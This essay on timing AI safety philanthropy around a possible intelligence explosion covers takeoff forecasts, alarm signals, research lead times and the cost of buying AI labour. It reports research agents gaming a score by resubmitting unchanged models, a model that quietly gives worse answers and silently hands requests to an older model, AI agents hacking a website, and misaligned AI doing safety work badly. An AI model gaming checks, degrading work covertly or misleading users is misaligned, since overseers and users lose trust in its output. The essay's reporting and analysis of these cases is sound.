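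The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates progress from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. In the summer of 2026 the project's forecasters added a step that the model had skipped, in which a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from a better training method. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. One forecaster then adjusted the results by hand. In a quarter of the simulations he set a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that matches top experts, to allow for steps that nobody can speed up. In many others he capped this period at two, five or ten years, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. A colleague shortened takeoff for the same reason. The forecasters all assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so government intervention could make takeoff longer.

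Forecasts of when the window will open are more common than forecasts of how long it will last, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. Clark was forecasting a date, and progress after it could still be slow if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

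Two papers from September 2026 take up that question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in the number of researchers or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Philip Trammell, who criticised the 2022 spending model, is one of them. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

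(return to research) × (extra research effort per point of AI capability) × (points of capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing power a company needs to reach a given level of AI capability. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the first quantity is about 1. The third is about 6.5, because each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for AI systems. The middle quantity, the increase in research effort from each point, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

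To estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models 16 points apart, the earlier one from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% a point. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required about a tenfold increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the loop isn't sustaining itself yet but seems to be getting stronger.

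That conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. One of the listed estimates, by Anson Ho, has efficiency growing tenfold a year when all stages of development count. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, which the fourfold figure would exceed. But METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4% a point, below that lower threshold. Spending on AI labour inside the companies has also risen fast, so research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes and the threshold is higher. A funder can't tell from these numbers whether the industry is above the threshold.

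Geoffrey Hinton, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, are among the signatories of the other paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that this could compress years of progress into months or less, though they grant that much is uncertain. GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI policy, explains the reasoning in a summary with the same title. A few thousand people work on the most advanced AI today, and since companies can run many copies of an AI system at once, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The two papers are compatible, because Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop while people still do much of the work, and Hinton's group is concerned with what happens after that. Together they suggest that a sudden takeoff is possible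 but hasn't started. This supports a large reserve less than if a funder could assume that a takeoff would never happen, or that it would happen next year with warning.

### Which signals could release the money?

In the 2022 spending model, the funder learns exactly how far away AGI is when a "fire alarm" goes off. Real signals are much less helpful. Benchmark scores are public, but Cotra told 80,000 Hours that every benchmark levels off as AI systems master it, and that even a perfect score on today's tests wouldn't convince her that a system was dangerous. She thinks the clearest evidence would be AI companies finding insights faster than before, though she called that signal very late. She would also like to know how many changes to a company's code AI has both written and reviewed, since very fast progress requires people to stop approving each step.

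Companies have reasons to keep such figures private, since a fast pace would attract imitators and a slow one would discourage investors. A company with a long lead might also keep its best systems to itself, so that outsiders see only weaker ones. Hinton and his co-authors want governments to require reports on the share of research that AI does, the pace of progress, how companies divide their research spending and how far they use AI in high-stakes research decisions, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report. If companies published these measures, a funder could use them as triggers for spending its reserve.

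Some figures that companies published in 2026 show AI's role in their research growing quickly, but they don't measure how much faster the research is going. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 35% faster. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used for AI coding inside the company had grown a hundredfold in six months, but that share could still be small because it may have started close to zero.

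Cunningham and colleagues describe how a real acceleration could still be a false alarm. In what they call a growth spurt, AI may speed up one part of the research, such as making existing programs run more efficiently, until the parts it can't improve limit further progress. If two stages of training each use half the computing, cutting one stage's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. They also think AI may improve quickly at work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, before it improves at anything else. A funder would then see signs of a takeoff while AI was still poor at much of the work the reserve was meant to buy.

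*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, concludes that new evidence may not settle disagreements about an intelligence explosion, because people who disagree start from different assumptions about how AI research works. It also says that an explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

A funder can still decide how sure it needs to be that an alarm is real before it spends. Suppose the foundation that pays out $10 million a month in a six-month window could find out by waiting three months. If it waits and the alarm was real, it misses the chance to spend $30 million, worth $60 million of today's grants when m is 2. If it acts at once and the alarm was false, it wastes at most $30 million. Acting is therefore better when the chance of a real alarm is above one in three. In general the cut-off is 1/(1 + m), so if money in the window did ten times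 as much good as money today, acting would be better at any chance above one in eleven.

A signal is weaker evidence if it would often appear even when the window stays closed. Suppose the foundation sees a 15% chance that the window opens this year. A signal that appears in 80% of years when it opens and 20% of years when it doesn't would raise that chance to 41%, which is enough to act. If the signal appeared in 50% of the years when the window doesn't open, the chance would rise only to 22%. The company figures from 2026 seem closer to this weaker signal, because rapid but ordinary progress would also produce most of them. Several such figures together add less evidence than they seem to when they come from the same few companies.

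Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, said he could imagine hesitating for a long time as a funder, for fear of spending $10 billion on an explosion that fizzled out. Cotra agreed that such a delay was likely. She suggested that her organisation track what share of its grants pays for AI labour, and check each year whether that share is rising fast enough to be large by the time it expects crunch time. A funder who does this depends less on any one alarm, but has less money left if the jump comes later than expected.

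## Which safety work has to be paid for years ahead?

A reserve can only buy what people can deliver before crunch time ends. Suppose crunch time lasts a year, as Ajeya Cotra expects, and a foundation needs the first three months to agree on a plan. It can then buy only things with a lead time (the time between paying for something and being able to use it) of nine months or less. It has to buy anything slower beforehand, when it doesn't yet know what it will need.

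### Five effects of timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described five effects that make an hour of work more or less valuable depending on when someone does it. One favours waiting and four favour starting early.

The reason to wait is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what will help against it. Ord imagined a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI wasn't the main danger, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway.

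Course setting means changing the direction of a whole effort, which does more good the earlier it happens. If a field is training specialists for one kind of AI system but will need generalists, a funder who notices after two years prevents far more wasted training than one who notices after ten. Self-improvement means gaining abilities that last and are easy to maintain, such as a researcher's training or a policy group's influence. People who gain them sooner can use them for longer. Growth means using work or money now to get more of it later. Ord thought that invested savings might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and that an hour of early recruiting could well yield a hundred hours later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

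The last effect is serial depth, meaning that some work has to be done in sequence. A safety team might have to learn how AI systems deceive their testers before it can write a reliable test for deception, and it might need that test to tell whether a new training method works. Hiring more people doesn't shorten the sequence much. Ord was less sure of this effect than of the others, because the business examples he knew suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

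He thought specific research done in 2014 might easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction might have ten times as much. He therefore recommended a decade of recruiting, training and strategy, with most direct research to follow. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, earns academic respect or keeps a movement together. One reader stressed the last exception, arguing that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about research.

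These arguments assumed a long wait. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI around 2040, and the median leading researcher around 2050. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. Over 25 years, even 10% growth multiplies effort by about eleven, close to Ord's factor of ten. Over three years, growth of 10–25% multiplies it by only 1.3 to 2. Nearsightedness also matters less over three years, because a nearer danger is easier to see. Serial depth matters more, because work that needs two years of successive steps takes up a small part of a 25-year wait but most of a three-year one. Ord trusted this effect least, but it matters most to a donor who expects AI soon.

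### How many others will help later?

A year after Ord's post, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do more direct work early. If AI comes in 50 years, many people will have had time to make it safe, but only those already at work can help if it comes in ten. Cotton-Barratt, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared an extra unit of work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with one aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years ahead ("later"):

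value of soon work / value of later work = p × n × r

He asked colleagues at the institute to estimate each factor.

| Factor | What it compares | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that AI comes soon, relative to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| n | How well people can aim today's work at each case | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| r | Total work the later problem will get, relative to the soon one | 10 | 1.4–30 |

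The formula includes r because Cotton-Barratt assumed that each doubling of the total work on a problem adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. The value of an extra hour is then inversely proportional to the total work. If the later problem gets ten times as much work as the soon one, an extra hour does ten times as much good on the soon one. With the median estimates, the product is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on the soon problem is about three times as valuable, even though AI is more likely to come later.

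His second model assumed, unlike the first, that work today attracts more work from others. Someone who raises the total done so far by 1% also raises every later total by 1%. The ratio of past work on the two problems, which his colleagues put at 3, therefore replaces r. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the soon case. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. He concluded only that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, and that the field might be neglecting the soon case. He suspected that one reason for any neglect is that few people want to spend twenty years on something that will very probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

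The answer depends quite a bit on how fast returns diminish, as Cotton-Barratt warned. If the good done grows with the square root of the work instead of its logarithm, the factor of 10 becomes 3.2 and the first model gives 1.04, which is almost no advantage.

Cotton-Barratt's reasoning also applies to nearer dates. If the field spends $1 billion in 2026 and 30% more each year after that, it will have spent $2.3 billion by the end of 2027 and $42.6 billion by the end of 2035. On his assumption, an extra hour of work would then matter over 18 times as much if AI arrives in 2027 rather than 2035. Yet Forethought's rough research note on timelines advises funders to aim at dates closer to 2035. It recommends aiming at the shortest timelines only to researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once. The two positions are compatible because Cotton-Barratt counted useful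 work, while funders must first turn money into work. Forethought thinks tens of billions of dollars would be hard to use well by the end of 2027, because there is too little time to start projects and train people.

### What takes longest to build

A course or mentoring programme takes weeks or months, which would fit inside crunch time. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to other donors, cites BlueDot Impact, whose online courses had trained more than 4,500 people, and MATS, which matches new researchers with experienced mentors. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, though some would surely have done so anyway. The experience that makes a researcher useful takes longer to gain, and a doctorate usually takes four to six years. *Your time might be more valuable than you think* explains that bringing someone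 into a field a year earlier adds a year at the experienced end, so each year of delay loses more than a beginner's year of work. A researcher who starts in 2026 will have three years' experience in 2029, while one who starts in 2028 will have one.

Organisations need time to become known. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, started in 2022. By October 2025 the UK government and the International AI Safety Report had cited its work. Coefficient Giving has since recommended another $68 million for Epoch over three years. It says this is more than double its support over the previous four years, which means it gave less than $34 million in that time. Redwood Research is a lab that studies how to keep AI systems safe even if they try to get round their safeguards. In 2026, after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Redwood's chief scientist helped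 run an independent investigation. A lab founded that month, with no record, could hardly have done so, however much money it had.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says one reason to hurry is that organisations need calendar time to expand, hire and make plans. The funder therefore considers money received today worth more than money arriving in two years, though it doesn't say how much more. It is also backing organisations before they have a record. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new group led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

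New organisations also need founders, who are scarce. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* estimates that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. The gaps include policy advice in many neglected countries and software to protect AI companies' secrets. The shortage of founders weakens the case for spending faster, because there are too few good projects to fund. It also weakens the case for a reserve, because the same gaps will remain when a takeoff begins unless somebody spends the preceding years finding and preparing people to fill them.

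Policy work is also slow because it depends on the political calendar. Money that arrives after an election can't affect it. Forethought's examples of strategies that need long timelines include supporting candidates for state or junior national offices, who may reach influential posts many years later, and building an AI safety community in China. Some people who work on AI safety policy want donors to give most of their money within the next couple of years. They argue that the first groups to frame a political issue shape later debate about it, and that officials trust advisers they have known for years. The argument about relationships is plausible, but the one about framing is weaker because a major event in AI could suddenly change the terms of the debate.

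The source of money also matters in politics. Coefficient Giving argued in its 2025 appeal that conservative groups benefit from conservative funders and European groups from European ones. It added that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source. A dollar from a new donor can therefore allow Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner, to give about one dollar more. For reasons like these, Coefficient Giving said it could typically offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety.

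People sometimes use that multiple as a reason to give now, but it compares two donors in the same year, not the same donor in two different years. Conservative donors may still be rare in 2029, so one who waits until then may keep the advantage. The multiple also comes from an organisation trying to recruit donors. The appeal's urgency rests on separate evidence that dangers are arriving faster than expected. In one survey, experts and forecasters estimated that if AI matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests, the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028. Leading models reached some of those abilities within months.

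Physical preparations, such as vaccines and food stocks, also need money in advance. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants, which aim to prevent and limit dangerous outbreaks, rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, though it doesn't say how much of this pays for equipment or stocks. The fastest vaccine development in history, against Covid-19, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine, and it drew on years of earlier research. At that speed, development would take up almost all of a one-year crunch time, and manufacturers would still have to make doses for billions of people. Farmers who sow winter wheat in autumn harvest it the following summer, so food for a year of failed harvests, or another way of producing it, has to be in place before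 the harvests fail.

It is easier to predict years ahead which physical supplies will be useful than which safety research will be. A good mask works against almost any airborne germ, including one nobody has thought of, whether an AI system or a laboratory accident released it. Supplies do expire, so a donor who buys ten years early may have to buy twice. But the donor can be fairly sure that masks will be useful in a pandemic and that factories won't be able to make enough of them in the first month.

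### Is research cheap now?

Donors have another reason to fund research early if it will cost more later. Funding for safety research has grown. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Redwood is to receive more than $70 million over two years. FAR.AI, another safety lab, announced that it had raised over $30 million in commitments during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

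Larger budgets don't prove that prices have risen. Epoch's renewed funding works out at $22.7 million a year, at least 2.7 times the previous rate of less than $8.5 million. But Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity over the same period, so the funder seems to be paying about as much per unit of capacity as before. This estimate is rough because it leaves out Epoch's other funders and compares an average of past years with a plan.

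The evidence that each researcher costs more is clearer. Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and for higher salaries to compete for top talent. Because about four-fifths of its grant money goes to salaries, a 25% rise in pay would mean that the same grant hires 17% fewer people. But Coefficient Giving also wrote in 2025 that AI progress had greatly increased the number of qualified people interested in safety, and that AI tools were helping researchers with tasks such as proving that software is correct. A researcher may therefore cost more than three years ago and also get more done. The published grants give totals but not staff numbers or costs per finding, so they can't show which change is larger.

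A donor who saves will have to pay future salaries. If a reserve grows 25% a year while salaries rise 20%, the number of people it can hire grows only about 4% a year. A funder using the earlier four-factor test should therefore divide G, the growth of the reserve, by the rise in salaries. AI companies compete for the same researchers, so salaries are likely to rise fastest when the companies' shares do, which is also when a reserve invested in those shares looks largest.

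### Is work close to the danger worth ten times more?

Paul Christiano, who had earlier led safety research at OpenAI, more recently made a claim similar to Ord's guess that early research has less than a tenth of its later value. In the comments under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a February 2023 post by the AI safety company Conjecture, he wrote that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe. He was discussing the speed of AI, not the timing of donations. He thought that faster progress now would mean slower progress later, so the world would lose some time early on, when safety work does little, and get part of it back near the end, when it does a great deal.

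He valued late time so highly because he expected people to invest more in safety as a risk became immediate, and research to become much more useful. He thought it fairly likely that he would decide in hindsight that really good safety work hadn't begun until researchers had systems in which they could study the risks directly. He offered no measurements, and he added that the average gap was smaller than tenfold.

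That last remark matters to funders. Suppose nine-tenths of today's work is worth a tenth as much as late work, but today's work as a whole is worth half as much. The remaining tenth must then be worth about four times as much as late work. These numbers are invented, but whenever the average project is worth much more than the typical one, a few projects must be very good. A donor who accepts Christiano's view should refuse most proposals today and pay generously for those few.

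His comment is also more than three years old. Researchers can now study deception in working AI systems, and Coefficient Giving says there are many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past. Part of the gain he was waiting for has therefore arrived, and the gap between 2026 and crunch time is probably smaller than the one he saw in 2023.

The main objection to leaving safety research until late is that it may be impossible to rush. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that safety research has to be done in sequence, while many people can speed up AI itself by working in parallel. If he is right, spending more later can't make up for lost years. Another commenter on Conjecture's post rejected this view, saying that Soares had given no real evidence or argument for it.

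There is some reason to doubt that AI research depends much less on sequential steps than safety research does. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* holds that "sequential progress can barely be sped up with more bodies", and applies this to progress in AI. If AI research also has to go through many steps in order, takeoff will be slower and safety researchers will have more time for their own steps. The need to work in sequence is most dangerous if it slows safety research but not AI research, which is what Soares expects.

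A funder can prepare for that case without deciding how likely it is. Suppose a research plan has four steps of six months each, and crunch time lasts a year. If the plan starts when crunch time does, it gets only halfway. If someone has paid for the first two steps beforehand, the reserve can pay for the other two and the result arrives in time. Because of nearsightedness, the funder will probably pick the wrong plan, so suppose only one in ten turns out to matter. Early steps tend to be small because a few people can do them, so say they cost $2 million per plan. For $20 million, the funder could start ten plans and have a 65% chance that at least one is needed, provided they don't all rest on the same mistaken idea about AI.

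In this example, each early grant has only a one in ten chance of mattering, in line with Ord's and Christiano's low estimates, but the late money still depends on the early grants. The early grants are also worth little without a reserve to finish the work. This changes if AI labour can shorten the steps. If each step took three months, all four would fit into the year, and the $20 million would only have started the work earlier.

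## What could money buy once AI can do safety research?

A funder who wants ten more safety researchers in 2026 has to find them, persuade them to leave other jobs and wait while they learn the field. If AI systems could do the same research, the funder could pay for computing time and run hundreds of them the same day. Hiring would no longer limit how quickly money could fund more research, so a reserve would be much more useful in a short crunch time.

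In an interview published by 80,000 Hours in February 2026, Ajeya Cotra suggested for this reason that most grant money might soon go to AI labour. A funder would buy API credits, which pay for using a company's AI over the internet, or rent GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. Her organisation was already buying ChatGPT subscriptions and credits for many grantees, so it would be expanding an existing practice.

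Cotra thought funders should buy AI labour as soon as it is useful for a given job, whether or not an intelligence explosion has begun. Crunch time matters because AI that is very good at AI research can help fill the gaps in its own abilities. A funder could pay for a system with skills that few customers want, such as biodefence or moral philosophy.

AI helped her friends in machine-learning research much more than it helped her decide on grants and write emails. Like Cunningham and colleagues, she expected AI to be best at work that is easy to check, and to do worse the further a task is from software and machine learning. A lot of technical safety research is close to those fields, while policy design and negotiation aren't. In one unlucky case she described, AI stays poor at everything except AI research until shortly before superintelligence, which would leave little to buy with a reserve.

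The buyer also has to check the work. An AI whose aims conflict with its users' would have a reason to do safety research and biodefence badly, since both make it harder for AI to take control. Cotra was fairly optimistic that people could still get useful work out of early systems by monitoring and restricting them.

### Research with a score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested whether Claude models can do safety research when a score measures their progress. Nine agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had to get a weak AI model to train a stronger one. This stands in for people overseeing AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two Anthropic researchers scored 0.23 in seven days. The agents scored 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours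 of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000 for the AI and the training runs.

Two people working eight hours a day for a week would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, so the agents cost about as much as the researchers and made much more progress. The agents' lead shrank outside the original test. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models.

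Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave newer agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the facts) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harm). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train a small model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The score combined three to five public benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. The evaluator rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and it kept another benchmark hidden from the agents.

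Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on the same task. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

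Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was also uneven. The people couldn't test an idea and revise it, whereas the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per failure and only the best one counted. An idea scored zero if it missed a single benchmark, which is hard on a first attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero. The team sees the result as evidence that people should choose the benchmarks, agents should search for methods, and people should refine what the agents find.

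Another comparison in the study matters more to funders. The agents did about equally well in the 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea and the 30 that didn't. So once good benchmarks exist, the agents may not need scarce experts to tell them what to try. But the agents do need several benchmarks, because the fixes they developed against only one didn't generalise.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result. But the monitor ran on the same Claude model as the agents, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A funder buying work from a more capable and less honest system would need a better way to catch cheating.

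### Research without a score

Many questions in AI safety have no benchmark. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, though neither was chosen for its importance to safety. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect a change in the kind of data a model receives. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of API credits and separate money for GPUs to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 6. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

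The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they dropped the ambitious hypotheses after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, an AI reviewer never recommended accepting a paper, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

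Both agents finished with more than half of their API credits unspent, so a larger grant would probably have made no difference. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used up all $3,000 in just over two days and still produced no new contribution.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the core team are also known to doubt that runaway AI self-improvement is coming soon. These biases probably don't explain the result, since the papers broke the conference's page limit and the AI reviewers rejected them too. Chen's team, two of whose three members work in Anthropic programmes, might be expected to have the opposite bias. The two sets of findings are still compatible, because agents can make very many attempts, which helps when there is an easy, reliable way to pick out the good ones.

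Suppose one in a hundred agent-written papers were good. At about $1,200 of API credits each, writing a hundred papers would cost $120,000. If an expert needed two days to judge each one, at $150 an hour, judging them all would cost $240,000. AI reviewers could remove most of the cost of judging if they can recognise good work, but Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether theirs could, because they had only bad papers to test them on.

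Funders can pay people to build benchmarks and test AI reviewers now, before crunch time, and each one that works will let AI labour take on another problem later. Cotra's 2023 call for benchmarks of AI agents led to $25 million in grants, which suggests what such a programme might cost. Benchmarks for the hardest cases will take longest to build. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous failures are too new or too rare to have benchmarks, and that others may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so each attempt takes days to score.

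### How many hours would $10 million buy?

The April experiment cost $18,000 for 800 hours, or about $22 an hour, including both the AI and the training runs. Chen and colleagues' estimate of $4 an hour is less complete because it covers only the API. The table shows how many years of full-time work $10 million would buy at several hourly costs, counting 2,000 hours as a year.

| What the funder pays for | Cost per hour | Hours | Years of full-time work |
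|---|---|---|---|
| A human researcher, at Chen and colleagues' rate | $150 | 66,700 | 33 |
| An agent with its training runs, April 2026 | $22 | 455,000 | 227 |
| The same agent, plus one hour of human checking for every ten hours | $37 | 270,000 | 135 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol using several agents at once, API only | About $60 | 167,000 | 83 |

The ratio of one hour of checking to ten is an assumption, and the last row divides the $3,000 by about 50 hours. At $22 an hour, $10 million buys nearly seven times as many hours from agents as from people. But an agent's hour may be worth more than a person's on a well-scored problem and almost nothing on an open question.

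The funder would still need to hire people to check the work, as the checking row shows. With $10 million, it would need 27,000 hours of human checking, or about 14 people for a year. With $1 billion, it would need about 1,350 people for a year, and they would have to know enough to catch a capable system's mistakes. A funder who expects to spend a reserve on AI labour within a year therefore has to recruit and train these people beforehand, or find ways for each person to check much more work.

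The funder should also consider who else would pay for the work. Companies already have a commercial reason to fix the failures that Chen's agents fixed, because they want models that don't lie to customers or give in to jailbreaks. Charitable money would add most in areas with fewer customers, such as biodefence and international negotiation, but Cotra expected AI to be weaker there.

As crunch time approaches, AI work of a given quality may get cheaper while the newest systems get more expensive, because AI's efficiency and the inputs to AI research have both been roughly tripling each year. If companies passed the whole efficiency gain on to customers, work that costs $22 an hour in 2026 would cost about $7 a year later and $2.40 the year after that. Companies may not pass it all on, and the best systems could still become more expensive to run. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $60 an hour, about seven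 times as much as Opus 4.8 on the same question, partly because it ran several agents at once. A saver can reasonably hope to buy 2026-quality work cheaply in 2028, but should budget much more per hour for the newest systems.

### Will the best AI be for sale?

Cotra thought AI labour might be hard to buy during an intelligence explosion. A leading company might keep its best system to itself, or sell it at a price few could pay, because it could use the same computing power to train the next one.

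She bet that customers could still buy good AI at the start of crunch time. She expected the leading companies to be within a month of each other, with little protection from competition or from investors who want revenue. She was much less sure about what would follow. When growth accelerates, the company that reaches a stage first pulls further ahead, and a company with a long lead can afford to stop selling. If she is right, a funder should buy early in the window, which makes it riskier to wait for proof that crunch time has begun.

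Anthropic's 2026 releases are an example of partial access. The company at first limited its Mythos-class models to a handful of organisations because it thought existing safeguards were inadequate. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a public version, Fable 5, followed less than three months later. Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model, remained available only to a small group of cyberdefenders, infrastructure providers and selected biology researchers. According to TechSpot, Fable 5 passed many requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8 without telling the user. A charity paying for Fable 5 to do biodefence research could therefore have received work from Opus 4.8 instead.

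AI research met a similar limit. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model, would quietly give worse answers when it detected work on cutting-edge AI development. The examples in Anthropic's documentation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), were systems for the first stage of training, large-scale training infrastructure and chip design. Anthropic's stated reason, which Interconnects reproduced, was concern about helping other developers build equally risky AI without equal safeguards. Willison noted that the company apologised after an outcry and said it would make the limits visible, but it kept them. Retraining a small model to be more honest isn't among the examples. Even so, the limits prevented Kirgis and colleagues, who are independent researchers, from testing Fable 5 on their research questions.

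A three-month delay is a small handicap at the 2026 pace but could be a large one in an intelligence explosion. Cotra said ten years of expected progress might take a year or two, or even six months. If it took one year, a customer three months behind would be using AI that was two and a half years out of date at today's pace of progress.

Outsiders could still buy access to older systems, or rent chips to run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Older systems may be good enough for some of the work. In an early test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an unfinished version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full safety training, closes 72%. The 65% may be too high, because Sonnet was trying to improve the score on the same automated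 audit used to measure the result. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the test provides little evidence about much stronger AI.

Outsiders are at the greatest disadvantage in getting access to unfinished models. Anyone could buy time on Sonnet 5, but only Anthropic had the unfinished Opus 4.8. A charity may need access to the model it wants to make safe even more than it needs the best AI to do the research.

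### Securing a supply in advance

A funder can prepare for high AI prices by owning assets that rise in value with them. Cotra's most extreme suggestion was to buy GPUs, rent them to businesses in normal times and switch them to safety work in crunch time. A milder one was to hold shares in Nvidia or other companies whose value depends on AI. Suppose a foundation has $100 million and the price of AI labour rises tenfold, from $22 to $220 an hour. Its cash would buy 455,000 hours instead of 4.5 million. If it had put half the money into chips whose value kept pace with the price of AI labour, the chips and remaining cash would together be worth 2.5 million hours.

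Physical chips would do worse, because they age and newer ones replace them. But they supply computing power directly, whereas a funder that sells shares might find no one selling computing power. The funder would also need a model to run on the chips. Cotra said the funder might have to make deals to put the latest models on its own machines, and a company guarding its secrets would be reluctant to agree. Without a deal, the funder would depend on open-weight models. The agents in all these experiments ran on Claude or GPT models, so the results don't show how much research quality the funder would lose by using open-weight models.

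A funder might get better access through an advance contract, paying a company now for the right to buy a fixed amount of AI labour later at an agreed price. To be worth much, the contract would have to cover the company's best internal system as well as its public one, and exempt agreed safety work from blocks like Fable 5's. A fee of 5% of the reserve would be worth paying if the contract made the remaining money do 5.3% more good. The weak point is enforcement. A company that broke its promise might owe damages, but a court would probably award them after the window for useful safety work had closed. A government could also forbid delivery. Contracts with several companies would protect better against a company breaking its promise than against a government ban.

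The remaining possibility is for the companies to do the work themselves, with their own computing power and unreleased models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI to help make later AI safe, but Cotra said they had not specified how much of their AI labour they would assign to this. She thought that if the plan failed, the most likely reason would be that competitive pressure had kept them from ever moving that labour to safety. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very able people might put the equivalent of only 100 on safety. Committing 10% would raise that to 10,000, at no cost to any charity.

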